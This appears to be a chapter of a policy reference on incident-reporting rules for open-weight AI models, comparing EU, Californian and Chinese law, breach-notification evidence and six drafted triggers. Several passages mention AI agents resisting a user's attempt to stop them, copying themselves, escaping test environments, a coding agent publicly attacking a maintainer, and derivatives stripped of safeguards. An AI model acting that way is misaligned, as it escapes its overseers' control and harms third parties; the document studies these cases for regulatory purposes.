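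California's definition has a similar effect because it depends on the computing power the developer itself has used. A company that fine-tunes another company's frontier model doesn't become a frontier developer unless its own training passes the threshold.

#### Developers in China

The leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies. The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and the Commission's guidelines count uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market. A provider based outside the EU whose model has systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU, even if the model is open source, and must report serious incidents whether or not it has signed the Code.

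A developer can try to avoid the duty to report by excluding the EU in its licence. Tencent's licence for some of its Hunyuan models excludes users there. Under the guidelines, if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider instead. That company would have to report on a model whose training it knows little about.

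American state laws have a shorter reach in practice. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes the act as covering frontier models developed or operated in New York. A model trained in Beijing is not developed in New York, and it is unclear whether its developer would owe a report because a stranger ran the model in Manhattan. California's definition of a frontier developer doesn't depend on where the company is, but the state's Attorney General would have trouble collecting a penalty from a company with no American assets.

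China's reporting rules also place the duty on whoever has custody of the affected system. Measures that took effect in November 2025 require organisations that operate networks in China to report serious cybersecurity incidents, in most cases within four hours, or within one hour for critical infrastructure operators. These measures could cover the theft of unreleased weights from a Chinese laboratory, but not what someone abroad does with a published copy, because that happens on someone else's network.

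China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China. If such a company finds that a user is breaking the law with its service, it must act against the user, keep records and tell the authorities. This is similar to a reporting duty on inference providers, which American law does not impose. A developer that only published weights would probably have nothing to report under these rules.

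China's closest equivalent to the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2021 rule, requires makers of network products to report security weaknesses to the industry ministry within two days of learning of them, whether or not anyone has exploited them. This gives the authority earlier notice than the European trigger does, but it also creates a central collection of unrepaired flaws that Western critics fear state hackers could use. The European act lets response teams delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances, partly to limit this kind of danger. A law that required prompt reports of newly found capabilities in public weights would need similar protection, especially because nobody could repair the copies already downloaded.

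China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, addresses published models more directly. According to Tse and colleagues' summary of its governance framework, the committee recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on shared rules, warn users about the risks of a downloaded model and specify prohibited uses. These recommendations concern information given at release more than reports afterwards.

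Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026. They found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses, and fewer than 30% had them for governing the open-source ecosystem.

### Does a duty to report discourage looking?

A company that must report what it knows has a reason to investigate less. Polinsky and Shavell formalized this argument in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012). In their model, a firm investigates its product more when disclosure is voluntary, because it can publish good results and withhold bad ones. Mandatory disclosure gives consumers more of what the firm knows, but the firm may learn less.

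The result depends on who pays for harm. Polinsky and Shavell found it when firms were not liable or were liable only for negligence. When firms had to pay for all the harm their products caused, compulsory and voluntary disclosure led to the same outcome. Open-weight developers seldom pay for what strangers do with their models, so the objection applies to them with some force.

Under HIPAA, a hospital counts as knowing about a breach once it would have known through reasonable diligence, so the reporting deadline can start running before the hospital actually finds out. This works tolerably well when the evidence is in the hospital's own building. It is much harder to decide what diligence requires of a developer whose model runs on thousands of unknown computers, and a court judging in hindsight might expect the developer to have seen every forum post.

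The Code instead makes monitoring a commitment separate from reporting. An authority can check whether a developer publishes a working address for complaints, reads what arrives and searches the main repositories, without first proving that the developer missed an incident. But the list in Measure 3.5 contains only examples, so a developer could choose the methods least likely to find anything.

The objection is also weaker for open-weight models because anyone can test public weights. A closed developer that stops testing may keep a fault hidden for years, but an open-weight developer that receives a researcher's findings can no longer claim ignorance. The remaining danger is that the developer makes itself hard to contact, which a requirement to maintain a reporting channel would address.

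The objection that a reporting duty discourages testing is strongest for a developer's own tests after release, such as fine-tuning a published model to see what an attacker could achieve. Only the developer knows about these tests, and it can avoid a reportable result by not running them. But hardly any open-weight developers have reported such tests, even with no duty to disclose the results. A reporting duty might deter some future tests, but there seems to be little existing testing for it to discourage.

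## What breach-notification laws detected and what they missed

In February 2005 ChoicePoint, a Georgia company, warned about 35,000 Californians by letter that strangers might have obtained their personal information. ChoicePoint collected records on individuals and sold them to insurers, banks, police departments and others. Criminals posing as small businesses had opened accounts and bought names, addresses, Social Security numbers and credit reports.

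The company had discovered the fraud four months earlier. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Treating Personal Data Too Casually*, the company said the sheriff's department investigating the case had asked it to delay the letters. But one of the department's officers said the department had told the company in November that it had to notify the Californians.

California was then the only state with a notification law, and ChoicePoint at first sent no letters to about 110,000 people in other states. Pew Charitable Trusts' *California Law on ID Theft Seen as Model* (2005) reports that ChoicePoint agreed to notify them only after attorneys general from 19 states pressed it to. By April, 26 states were considering notification laws. Washington's law took effect in July, according to the Washington Attorney General's Office.

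ChoicePoint's total of 145,000 counted only people whose records the criminals accessed after July 1, 2003, when California's law took effect, according to the ACLU's *The ChoicePoint ID Theft Case*. The privacy group EPIC wrote to the company that investigators thought the fraud might have affected up to 400,000 people. By the end of 2005, ChoicePoint had notified about 163,000.

Most of these people weren't ChoicePoint's customers, and many had never heard of it. Without the letters they would have had little chance of connecting a fraud to the company.

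### What the notices brought to light

Other companies soon disclosed breaches. Bank of America had lost computer tapes with data on 1.2 million federal employees, and hackers had obtained 32,000 records from LexisNexis, another data company. By October 2007 the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse had counted more than 166 million exposed records since the ChoicePoint case. Jones writes in *Data Breaches* that the Clearinghouse credited California's law with bringing most of them to light. The count couldn't show whether breaches had become more common, because there was no comparable record of earlier ones.

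The notices also showed how organisations were losing data. Jones cites a study of breaches from January 2005 to May 2006, in which government agencies lost data mainly through stolen devices and accidental publication online, while hackers caused more than half of the breaches at educational institutions. A university could conclude that it should worry about intruders at least as much as about lost laptops. Educational institutions accounted for nearly 43% of reported breaches, which could mean either that their security was weak or that they were more willing to admit mistakes.

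Publicity could also expose repeated failures. ChoicePoint's chief executive told reporters that nothing like the 2005 case had happened before. The press soon reported that fraudsters had accessed at least 7,000 of the company's records in 2002, and that the company had apparently told none of the people affected. If companies must notify a regulator of each breach, the regulator can check such statements against its files.

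Notices can also reveal that several companies' breaches began at a shared supplier. In 2017 the travel company Sabre suffered a breach of a reservation system that other businesses used. *On the Evolution of Data Breach Reporting Patterns and Frequency* (Avanzi, Tan and colleagues, 2025) explains that those businesses had to file their own notices, so the incident appears many times in the states' records. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's database lists it once, under Sabre. An official reading the separate notices could see how many businesses had depended on the same system.

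### Why the counts are hard to compare

Researchers have disagreed about whether breaches are becoming more frequent. Avanzi and colleagues tried to settle the question with notices published by the attorneys general of California, Delaware, Indiana, Maine, Montana, North Dakota, Oregon and Washington. These eight states gave the dates of both the breach and the report.

The states' rules produce very different lists of breaches. Indiana requires companies to report every breach that affects a resident, while Washington requires a report only if a breach affects more than 500 residents. Only 7% of the breaches on Indiana's list were that large, compared with 90% on Washington's. If Indiana adopted Washington's rule, its list could shrink by about 93% without any improvement in security.

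A new reporting duty can distort a trend even more. In Australia, notifications rose by 712% in the first year of compulsory reporting from the previous year, when reporting was voluntary. In their study of US states, Avanzi and colleagues therefore left out breaches from before each state's duty began, and compared states only on breaches of similar size.

They also had to allow for late reports, which make it seem that fewer breaches happened in recent months than really did. They grouped the breaches by the quarter in which each one happened and by how long the report took to arrive, then used the pattern in older quarters to estimate how many recent breaches companies had still to report. After this correction, the number of breaches was fairly stable until 2020 and rose afterwards in all the states they studied.

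Reporting delays were also getting longer, so a method that assumed constant delays would have underestimated the recent rise. The states' records don't show why delays grew. Only Maine gave the dates on which companies discovered their breaches, and only for three years. Elsewhere, a longer delay could mean that companies were slower to notice intruders or slower to tell anyone. The letters seldom help, because most of those Bisogni studied left out at least one of the two dates.

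Breaches at suppliers make the trend in notices harder to interpret, because a rise could mean that suppliers are having more breaches or that each breach now affects more of their clients.

### What nobody had to report

An organization can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. Hackers had access to a database at the University of California, Los Angeles, from October 2005 until the university noticed them in November 2006. The database held records on about 800,000 current and former students and staff. A breach at Ohio University lasted 13 months because the university had stopped updating a retired server but never disconnected it.

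The laws also leave out much of what a company can lose. If a thief copies only product designs or the weights of an unreleased AI model, an ordinary state breach law wouldn't require the company to tell anyone, because the thief took no names or Social Security numbers.

Espionage often falls outside the laws for the same reason. A foreign intelligence service may want a company's correspondence, which need not contain any of the listed data. Microsoft, for example, disclosed the state-backed break-in to its email in a filing for investors. Even if spies take Social Security numbers, they have little reason to open credit cards with them, so the harm would be missing from the identity-theft figures that researchers use to judge whether breach laws work.

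### Whether warnings protected people

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated that breach-notification laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. They used identity theft complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. Counts of reported breaches can't show whether the warnings reduced identity theft, because the counts rise as soon as a law forces companies to disclose breaches.

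A working draft by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti describes the method in more detail. They grouped monthly FTC figures into six-month periods for all 50 states, giving 800 observations. Forty-five states had a law by the end of 2009, but they adopted them at different times, so the model could compare states that had just adopted a law with states that had not. It also accounted for lasting differences between states, national trends, and changes in factors such as unemployment and other kinds of fraud.

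The draft put the reduction at 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. When the outcome was complaints per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm of total complaints, the reduction was about 4% and only marginally significant. Stricter laws did no better than weaker ones, and the effect did not clearly grow as the laws aged.

The draft's figures cover identity theft from every source, including stolen wallets. The highest estimate in the surveys it cites is that 35% of identity theft came from information held by businesses. If a 5.7% fall in the total came entirely from that share, identity theft from businesses' data would have fallen by about a sixth.

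That is a large effect, given how few people seem to have acted on the letters. Fewer than 10% of the people ChoicePoint notified accepted its offer of free credit monitoring, and in another survey 44% of identity-theft victims had ignored their notification letters. Recipients may have protected themselves in other ways, such as checking their bank statements, and companies may have improved their security. The estimate may also be too high.

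Kesari used complaints from 2000 onwards to compare the effects of different provisions. These are the results for the provisions other than the rule on stolen encryption keys.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | Down 5.6% |
| Duty to notify a state regulator | Down 9.6% |
| Fixed deadline for notice | Down 9.3% |
| Duty to notify credit agencies | Down 7.7% |
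| Right for customers to sue | Down 3.4% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | Up 4.9% |

The estimate for the basic duty is close to that of Romanosky and colleagues, although the methods differ. But both studies rely on FTC complaint data, so any flaw in that data could affect both. The estimate for deadlines is the least reliable in the table, because the comparison group matched the earlier record of states with deadlines much less closely than it did for the other provisions.

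The last row is the most surprising because it suggests that people were no safer in states that made companies report every breach, however minor. Kesari finds little evidence that this is because extra notices prompted people to report more of the identity theft that happened. Another possible explanation is that people tire of warnings.

All of these estimates would be too low if one state's law also protected people in other states. ChoicePoint notified people across the country because of a California law. If other companies did the same, people in states without a law also received warnings, and comparing states with and without laws would miss part of the benefit.

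The laws certainly produced warnings that people would not otherwise have received, but the evidence that these warnings reduced identity theft is moderate. Two studies found a modest fall, while the state-law comparison discussed under encryption exemptions found no later decline in data misuse.

Warnings also help more when the recipient can act on them effectively. In 2005 Chris Hoofnagle of EPIC told Pew Charitable Trusts that a credit freeze, which blocks access to a person's credit record, was "much more important than notice". A thief can't easily open an account in someone's name if lenders can't check the record. At the time only California, Louisiana, Texas and Vermont let people freeze their records.

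### What regulators did with the notices

Strong evidence shows that notices informed regulators. Without California's law, the attorneys general who pressed ChoicePoint to notify everyone might never have heard of the fraud. The company later settled with the FTC and, according to InternetNews' *ChoicePoint Settles With 44 States in Data Losses*, with 44 states. ChoicePoint apparently told nobody about the 2002 case, which led to no similar action at the time.

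Whether informing regulators made people safer is less certain. Kesari estimated that a duty to notify a regulator reduced identity-theft reports by almost twice as much as the basic duty to notify customers. Regulators have more expertise and resources than ordinary customers, and they can investigate. But the study can't show whether regulators investigated, or whether companies took more care because they expected an investigation. A state that adds this duty may also tighten other parts of its law, which would make the duty's effect hard to isolate.

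### Whether companies changed their conduct

Supporters of notification laws also expected fear of embarrassment to make companies protect data better. If customers avoid a company that has lost their data, its competitors have a reason to improve their own security.

*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) looked for this loss of business at Home Depot, the largest American home-improvement retailer. Over several months in 2014, criminals stole 56 million of its customers' card numbers. The company seems to have learned of the theft only when the journalist Brian Krebs reported it that September.

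Hydari and colleagues obtained one large bank's record of debit-card purchases at 302 Home Depot stores over 20 weeks. All the stores belonged to the breached company, so none could serve as an unaffected comparison. Instead, they compared the 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main competitor, with the other 114. Customers could switch easily only if there was a Lowe's nearby, so if they were punishing Home Depot, sales should have fallen further at the 188 stores.

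They found no such difference in sales or in the number of visits. The result held when they changed the three-mile limit and when they looked separately at stores with high and low sales.

The margin of error for sales is wide enough to include a fall of about 16% at the stores near a Lowe's, while the margin for visits rules out a fall of more than about 5%. The design would also miss any loss of customers that was equal in both groups of stores. Hydari and colleagues cite a study of another retailer in which customers spent less through the breached sales channel, although the effect faded and some of them moved to another of the retailer's channels.

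The study tests one reason companies might improve their security, and doesn't measure security itself. Companies may also fear lawsuits, fines and the cost of notifying people, though they can often bear these costs. According to Romanosky and colleagues, ChoicePoint paid $26 million in fines and fees and was still valuable enough for a larger company to buy. The retailer TJX reported costs of $178 million from its breach, but its quarterly profit was up 47% a year later.

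Home Depot's breach suggests that companies don't always learn from others' disclosures. The malware on its registers was a variant of a program that criminals had used against the retailer Target in 2013, in a widely publicized breach.

The evidence that notification by itself improves companies' conduct is weak, particularly since the number and size of breaches did not fall after states passed breach-notification laws. Surveys do suggest that the laws encouraged companies to buy encryption. ChoicePoint's spokesman also said that the company was changing its practices as a result of its talks with the states, but this change followed pressure from officials rather than a loss of customers.

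### What a report about a public model could achieve

The developer of an open-weight model can't write to potential victims as ChoicePoint did, but it could warn organisations that can respond. If someone has fine-tuned a model to imitate a particular bank, the bank can alert its customers. If a model proves good at attacking browsers, browser makers can try to deliver fixes to users sooner after publishing them.

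A public warning might also tell attackers which model to download. The U.S. government faced a similar problem in May 2006, after a thief took a laptop holding data on more than 26 million veterans. It waited 19 days to tell them, partly because an announcement might have shown the thief what he had, and partly in the hope of recovering the data. Published weights can't be recovered, so the only good reason to delay a warning would be to give defenders time to prepare.

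Informing an authority is the most realistic aim, because it doesn't depend on recalling the model or finding every victim. An authority could also connect separate reports, as the Sabre notices made possible, and recognise that faults in several products came from the same base model. But it would learn only of problems that somebody had noticed, and even universities missed intruders for a year.

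Reports can't make the published version safer, but they might affect whether and how the developer releases the next one. Experience with data breaches gives little reason to expect embarrassment alone to change those decisions. Incident reports under SB 53 also aren't public, so customers and competitors might never learn of them. A developer is more likely to change its plans if the authority that receives the reports can question it about them before the next release.

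## Drafting triggers for models anyone can download

No law yet has triggers written specifically for published weights. The six drafts in this section are this reference's own illustrations, and their numbers are placeholders that a legislature would have to justify. The drafts would add to California's four categories of critical safety incident, which are still needed because a developer can lose control of the models it runs itself.

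### Rules common to all six drafts

Three of the drafts refer to a "listed danger". An authority would publish a short list of dangerous abilities, such as giving a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, or breaking into a defended network without a person directing each step. A model would have a listed danger if it showed the ability as released, or if someone could bring it out with fine-tuning that took less than 1% of the original training computation. Tse and colleagues explain that fine-tuning has to count because an open-weight developer must judge the most that a well-resourced person could extract from the weights, whereas a closed developer can judge the system it runs. A list of abilities would also cover efficiently trained models that fall below California's computing threshold.

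In each draft, the deadline runs from when the reporter has reason to believe that the event has happened. A reporter would have reason to believe this once a responsible employee learned of specific, credible evidence, or three business days after the evidence arrived at the reporter's published contact address, whichever came first. An unread inbox would therefore delay the deadline by at most three business days. SB 53, in AGORA's copy, already requires frontier developers to include a way for the public to contact them in the transparency report for each new model.

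The first report could be a few lines long. When quick reporting would interfere with the response, Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice, followed by a fuller account after the event.

Follow-up reports need an end point. Under the European Commission's text, a signatory must update its report on an unresolved incident at least every four weeks. An incident is resolved once the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. A developer that could find no way to reduce the risk from published weights might have to file 13 updates a year indefinitely. Under the drafts, the authority would close a case once the reporter had reported what it knew, and reopen it if new evidence appeared.

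### Six draft triggers

#### A leak before a planned release

- Event: someone obtains, without the developer's permission, the weights of a model that the developer plans to publish.
- Threshold: none. The developer need not show that anyone has suffered harm.
- Exclusion: the leaked copy has no listed danger beyond those of a model that anyone can already download.
- Reporter: the developer. A testing partner that discovers the leak must tell the developer immediately.
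- Clock: 72 hours, or before the developer publishes the weights if that is sooner.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions that together justify a report before any harm occurs: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is highly likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm. A leak usually meets the first and third conditions. Whether it meets the second depends on the model, so the exclusion removes leaks that give a thief nothing new.

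The exclusion compares dangers one at a time, which avoids the EU Code's uncertainty over "inferior" models. The clock also prevents a developer from escaping the duty by releasing the model early. In a state with no general trigger for theft, the drafter should delete "that the developer plans to publish" to cover all unpublished weights.

#### Tampering with official files

- Event: someone alters, without permission, the files that a hosting site presents as the developer's own, or uploads altered files under a name that users could easily mistake for the developer's.
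- Threshold: at least one outsider has downloaded the altered files.
- Exclusion: accidental corruption, and derivatives that their makers have clearly labelled.
- Reporter: the hosting site or the developer, whichever finds out first. It must also tell the other.
- Clock: 24 hours for a first notice and 72 hours for a fuller account.

This draft sets a short deadline because companies that have unknowingly installed a sabotaged model will want to replace it as soon as somebody warns them.

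Automatic scanning can't serve as the trigger on its own. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes Guardian, a commercial scanner that has helped find vulnerabilities in thousands of open-source models on platforms such as Hugging Face. Many of these vulnerabilities could come from careless programming, so the draft also requires reason to believe that someone tampered with the files.

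#### A capability found after release

- Event: a test shows that a published model has a listed danger that the developer's published assessment did not attribute to it.
- Threshold: the tester has given enough detail for a specialist to repeat the test.
- Exclusion: findings that add nothing to an earlier report. The developer's own tests are not exempt.
- Reporter: the developer. Outside researchers may report but don't have to.
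- Clock: seven days for a first notice and 30 days for the developer's own check.

The developer's published assessment sets the baseline for reporting, but many developers have published very little. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation of open-weight models and found no mention of tamper-resistant training in any of them, and no mention of staged release or methods for tracing derivatives in any technical report. If there were no baseline where a developer had published nothing, the least open developers would never have to report. The draft would therefore treat a developer's silence about a danger as a claim that the model doesn't pose it.

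If developers owe no report for dangers they described at release, they have a reason to disclose them then. Some might try to avoid reporting by warning vaguely that a model could assist with any kind of attack, so only statements backed by test results should count. OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss would be a usable baseline, because it gives results for a version the company deliberately fine-tuned to be dangerous. If an outside team raised the same model's capabilities past OpenAI's "High" level in biology, a report would clearly be due.

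The EU Code already has a similar trigger. Signatories must update their safety report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that new developments have materially undermined their case for its safety. But they need only finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time", then give the EU's AI Office access within five business days of confirming it. The draft would add a fixed deadline for the first warning.

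#### A widely available derivative with a confirmed danger

- Event: someone publishes a derivative from which they or somebody else has removed the safeguards.
- Threshold: a test confirms that the derivative has a listed danger, and more than 1,000 accounts have downloaded it.
- Exclusion: derivatives that only vetted researchers or security teams can obtain, and repeat uploads of a file that the site has already reported.
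- Reporter: the hosting site. If the site does not report, a developer that knows of the derivative must do so.
- Clock: 72 hours from when the reporter has reason to believe that the derivative meets both parts of the threshold.

Thousands of derivatives have had their refusals removed, so the trigger relies mainly on the confirmed danger to narrow down which ones it covers. A site could limit its testing to derivatives of models that the authority had already linked to a listed danger.

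A reporting rule should exempt private copies used for defence, because defenders sometimes need models that refuse less. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that after the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company's response team asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the requests contained real attack commands, so the team finished the work with a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The account doesn't suggest that the team had altered the model, but it shows why a security team might want a version without refusals.

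#### Serious harm or an attempt at it

- Event: a published model, or a derivative of one, materially contributes to serious harm or to an attempt to cause it.
- Threshold: credible evidence links the model to a death, a serious injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure or losses of at least $1 million, or to an attempt that could have caused one of these. Losses from cases involving the same derivative count together.
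- Exclusion: help that the person could have found just as easily in an ordinary reference work, and security tests that the target has authorised.
- Reporter: the developer. A hosting site or inference provider with evidence must pass it to the developer, or report it directly if the developer is unknown or doesn't respond.
- Clock: 72 hours after the reporter has reason to believe that the model was involved, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

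The draft requires the model to have contributed materially to the harm, but the reporter doesn't have to show that the harm would have been impossible without it. The duty to report would still apply if an equally capable rival model existed.

The word "attempt" also raises the problem of intent. Gomez and colleagues left a person's intent out of their criteria because officials can rarely determine it when a report arrives, and a developer would find it even harder. The draft should therefore cover only attempts whose purpose is plain, for instance because the police have charged someone or the recovered messages discuss the target.

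#### A model acting outside its user's control

- Event: an AI agent running on a published model or a derivative keeps acting after its user tries to stop it, or copies itself or enters another system without the user's instruction.
- Threshold: the agent's actions injure someone or reach beyond the systems that the user set aside for it.
- Exclusion: tests in which the agent stays inside the test environment, even if it tries to leave.
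- Reporter: the organisation running the agent, which must also tell the developer. Private individuals may report but don't have to.
- Clock: 72 hours.

The duty falls on the organisation running the agent because it holds the evidence. Arnold and Llerena list questions that outsiders asked about the Hugging Face break-in, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and how long it took to stop them. The developer of a downloaded model would know none of this.

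The threshold also excludes everyday mistakes, such as an agent deleting its user's own files, because the agent has stayed within the systems its user gave it.

### Six cases under three sets of rules

The table shows how SB 53, the EU Code and the draft triggers apply to six invented cases. In each case, the developer is large enough for SB 53 to cover it and the model, and has signed the Code.

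| Case | Drafts | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model with new dangers from a testing partner a week before release, and nobody is hurt | Developer reports within 72 hours | No report | Developer reports within five days |
| Researchers find that fine-tuning gives a published model a listed danger that its developer had not disclosed | Developer reports within seven days | No report | No incident report, but the developer may have to update its safety report |
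| A stripped copy with a known, confirmed danger has 40 downloads | Hosting site includes it in a yearly summary | No report | No incident report |
| Police trace malware to a model on a gang's own server, and the damage is $3 million | Developer reports within 72 hours of learning that its model was involved | No report | Developer reports within five days of learning this, if the breach is serious |
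| A derivative writes messages that defraud 30,000 people of $400 each | Prompt report once evidence links enough cases, and otherwise a yearly count | No report | Unclear |
| A security firm's agent, running on downloaded weights, escapes a test and breaks into a stranger's server | Firm reports within 72 hours | No report | Developer reports within five days of learning this, if the breach is serious |

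SB 53 requires no report in any of these cases, since none of them involves an injury, mass harm or a model deceiving its developer. The comparison favours the drafts because all six cases concern weights that are public or soon will be. SB 53 would do better in a case where a model deceived its developer on the company's own servers, because none of the drafts covers that.

In the malware case, the drafts and the Code would probably lead to a report only if the police recovered the gang's weights and told the developer about them.

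The stripped copy with 40 downloads shows a weakness in counting downloads, because a capable gang needs only one copy. The draft leaves this gap to keep the number of reports manageable. If the copy revealed a danger that the developer had not disclosed, the trigger for new capabilities would apply regardless of downloads.

At $400 each, it would take 2,500 linked frauds to reach the draft's $1 million threshold. The Code lets a signatory report several similar serious incidents together, but each fraud may have to be serious on its own to count, and a $400 loss probably isn't. Neither approach helps if the victims' banks never discover that the messages came from the same derivative model.

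### A framework tried on ten documented incidents

Gomez and colleagues provide a test based on real incidents. Their framework sorts AI incidents into those that need international coordination ("escalate"), those that call for support or information sharing ("alert"), and those that need no international response ("discard"). It uses eight of 27 candidate criteria and was assessed against the law as of April 2026.

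An official first asks whether AI was a causal factor, then whether an existing legal exclusion, such as one for military use, applies. The official immediately escalates any incident involving help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of weights or loss of the developer's control, even without confirmed harm. For other incidents, the official checks whether earlier ones had the same cause, then assesses the type and severity of harm, whether it crosses borders, and whether it is irreversible. A near miss can still produce an alert.

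The team applied the framework to ten incidents and classified five as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The framework worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI had a clear role, such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code.

One of its immediate triggers, "loss of developer control", would not work for published weights. Developers lose control of a model's copies on the day they release them, so every open-weight release would meet the trigger. Gomez and colleagues identify the same problem with standing conditions, their term for continuing harms with no clear beginning or end. Their example is psychological harm from chatbots, which always crosses borders. If crossing borders is enough to escalate, escalation is constant, and if it is not, the authority never learns of the harm. The drafts avoid this by referring to the user's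 loss of control, which can happen on a particular day.

Some of the ten incidents would have been harder to catch if the models had been open-weight. At the peak, users of the Grok chatbot created about 6,700 nonconsensual sexualised images an hour. Each image might count as a moderate harm, but assessing them together led to escalation under the framework. Outsiders could observe the pattern because Grok ran as a central service. If people had made the same images with a downloaded model on their own computers, nobody could have counted them.

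The drafts would also do badly on that incident because their threshold counts deaths, injuries, disruption and financial loss, and a humiliating image may cause none of these. Gomez and colleagues had a similar difficulty. The images didn't reach the second-highest severity level in any single category of harm, so the "escalate" result depended on judging the combined harm. A legislature that wanted reports of such cases would have to name them in the trigger.

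In another incident, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution. Nobody identified the operator or the underlying model, but the framework still produced an alert because it starts from the incident. The drafts instead start with who must report, so if the operator stayed silent, nobody else would have to file, and the authority would have to rely on a voluntary report from the maintainer.

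The framework excluded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because the accused already knew some toxicology and investigators had not confirmed that AI played a part. The draft on serious harm would also exclude the case until credible evidence appeared. With open-weight models, that evidence may take months to emerge, so an authority should keep unconfirmed cases on file.

The exercise shows whether the criteria catch known incidents, but not how many unimportant reports they would produce, because the team ran the framework on ten notable cases and not on a large sample of ordinary ones.

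### How many reports would concern a real danger

Suppose a hosting site holds 2,010 derivatives of one published model, all with their refusals removed. Extra training has given ten of them a listed danger, and the other 2,000 are harmless. The site runs an automatic test that catches eight of the ten dangerous derivatives but wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. These figures are invented.

The test would produce 108 reports, and only eight would concern a dangerous derivative. The other 100 would be mistakes, because the site would run a test with a 5% error rate on 2,000 harmless files.

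If the site must also meet a second condition before reporting, such as having a specialist repeat the test by hand, false alarms fall to 0.5% of the harmless files, but only six of the dangerous files meet that condition.

| | Automatic test alone | Test and second condition |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous derivatives reported | 8 | 6 |
| Harmless derivatives reported | 100 | 10 |
| Total reports | 108 | 16 |
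| Share of reports that are real | 7% | 38% |
| Dangerous derivatives missed | 2 | 4 |

The looser rule finds two more dangerous derivatives but produces 92 more reports, or 46 for each extra derivative. If an official needs half a day to check a report, the looser rule takes 54 days of work and the stricter one takes eight. The extra 46 days would easily be justified to find two models that could help someone start a pandemic, but probably not to find two that write convincing spam. The authority could therefore set a looser condition for biological dangers than for fraud.

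The share of real reports also depends on how common dangerous derivatives are. If 100 derivatives were dangerous instead of ten, the same automatic test would catch 80 and still flag 100 harmless files, so 44% of the reports would be real. This is a good reason to test only derivatives of models with a known danger, since testing everything would mostly add harmless files.

The site could report 16 of the flagged files promptly and put the other 92 in a periodic list, which would contain two dangerous derivatives and 90 harmless ones. Officials could check a sample of the list, starting with the most downloaded files. Two other dangerous derivatives would still go unreported because the automatic test never flagged them.

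If the second condition is a minimum number of downloads, the site will miss derivatives that few people have, but a second technical test could cause it to miss a popular one.

### When a yearly summary works better

A yearly summary works better than individual reports when cases are common, no single case calls for a response, and the authority mainly needs the total. Examples include derivatives stripped of their safeguards but with no confirmed danger, and small frauds that nobody has linked. Officials would spend time on a separate form for each case and learn little. The two-track rule for health breaches divides cases in a similar way.

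Individual reports are better than summaries when someone can act within days or when the event is of a new kind. If a derivative uploaded in January were reported only in a summary, the authority might not learn of it for more than a year, and attackers could have used it many times by then.

A change in the total number of cases can itself warrant a prompt report. Gomez and colleagues recommend that authorities watch for abnormal changes in the rate, severity or distribution of a continuing harm, much as banks track fraud losses against a normal level. If a hosting site usually received 40 versions of a model with the safeguards removed each month and then received 200, it could tell the authority straight away without deciding whether any one of them was dangerous.

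This method needs a record of what is normal, and hardly any such record exists for AI. Gomez and colleagues note that few recorded incidents are available and that private developers hold most of the usage data, and they warn that developers who set their own baselines will set them differently. The authority would first need summaries with fixed categories, and could set limits after a few years of figures. The categories should include the base model, the type of use and the type of harm. Sidhu and colleagues mention a simple way to handle uncertain dates, marking each one as known, estimated or unknown.

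Summaries may also encourage developers to look for problems. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise reports, so developers that search carefully don't suffer for finding more problems.

### What a recipient could do with a report

Critics of these triggers could reasonably object that a published model can't be recalled after an incident is reported. Arnold and Llerena make the related argument that information is only as valuable as the actions it informs, and that a report sent to a state agency with little authority brings the burden of reporting without most of the benefit. A recipient could still use a report in several ways.

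Incident reports could help warn defenders such as banks and browser makers. The developers of closed models may need warnings too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that attackers may use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models, which are monitored more closely and are harder to probe directly.

California's law doesn't clearly provide for such warnings. SB 53 allows the Attorney General or Cal OES to send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it doesn't list banks, software companies or hosting sites as recipients. A law on published weights should expressly allow the authority to give defenders the information they need. For reports that matter in several countries, Arnold and Llerena point to a provision of the EU AI Act that allows information sharing with non-EU countries under confidentiality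 agreements.

The recipient could also ask hosting sites to remove a dangerous derivative. Tse and colleagues regard distribution platforms as one of the main points of control left after release. If a public model proves unacceptably dangerous, they would shift the response to the wider group of companies that host and use it. Removal wouldn't affect copies that people already have, but an authority could send the file's digital fingerprint to other sites to help them block exact copies. An uploader could get around the block by changing the file slightly.

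An incident report could also influence the next release. Signatories to the EU Code must consider information about serious incidents when they estimate a model's risk, and may proceed with a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. A serious incident or near miss involving "the model or a similar model" is one of the Code's grounds for updating a safety report. An authority that shared a summary of one developer's incident report could therefore oblige other signatories, which might otherwise never learn of the incident, to re-examine their own models.

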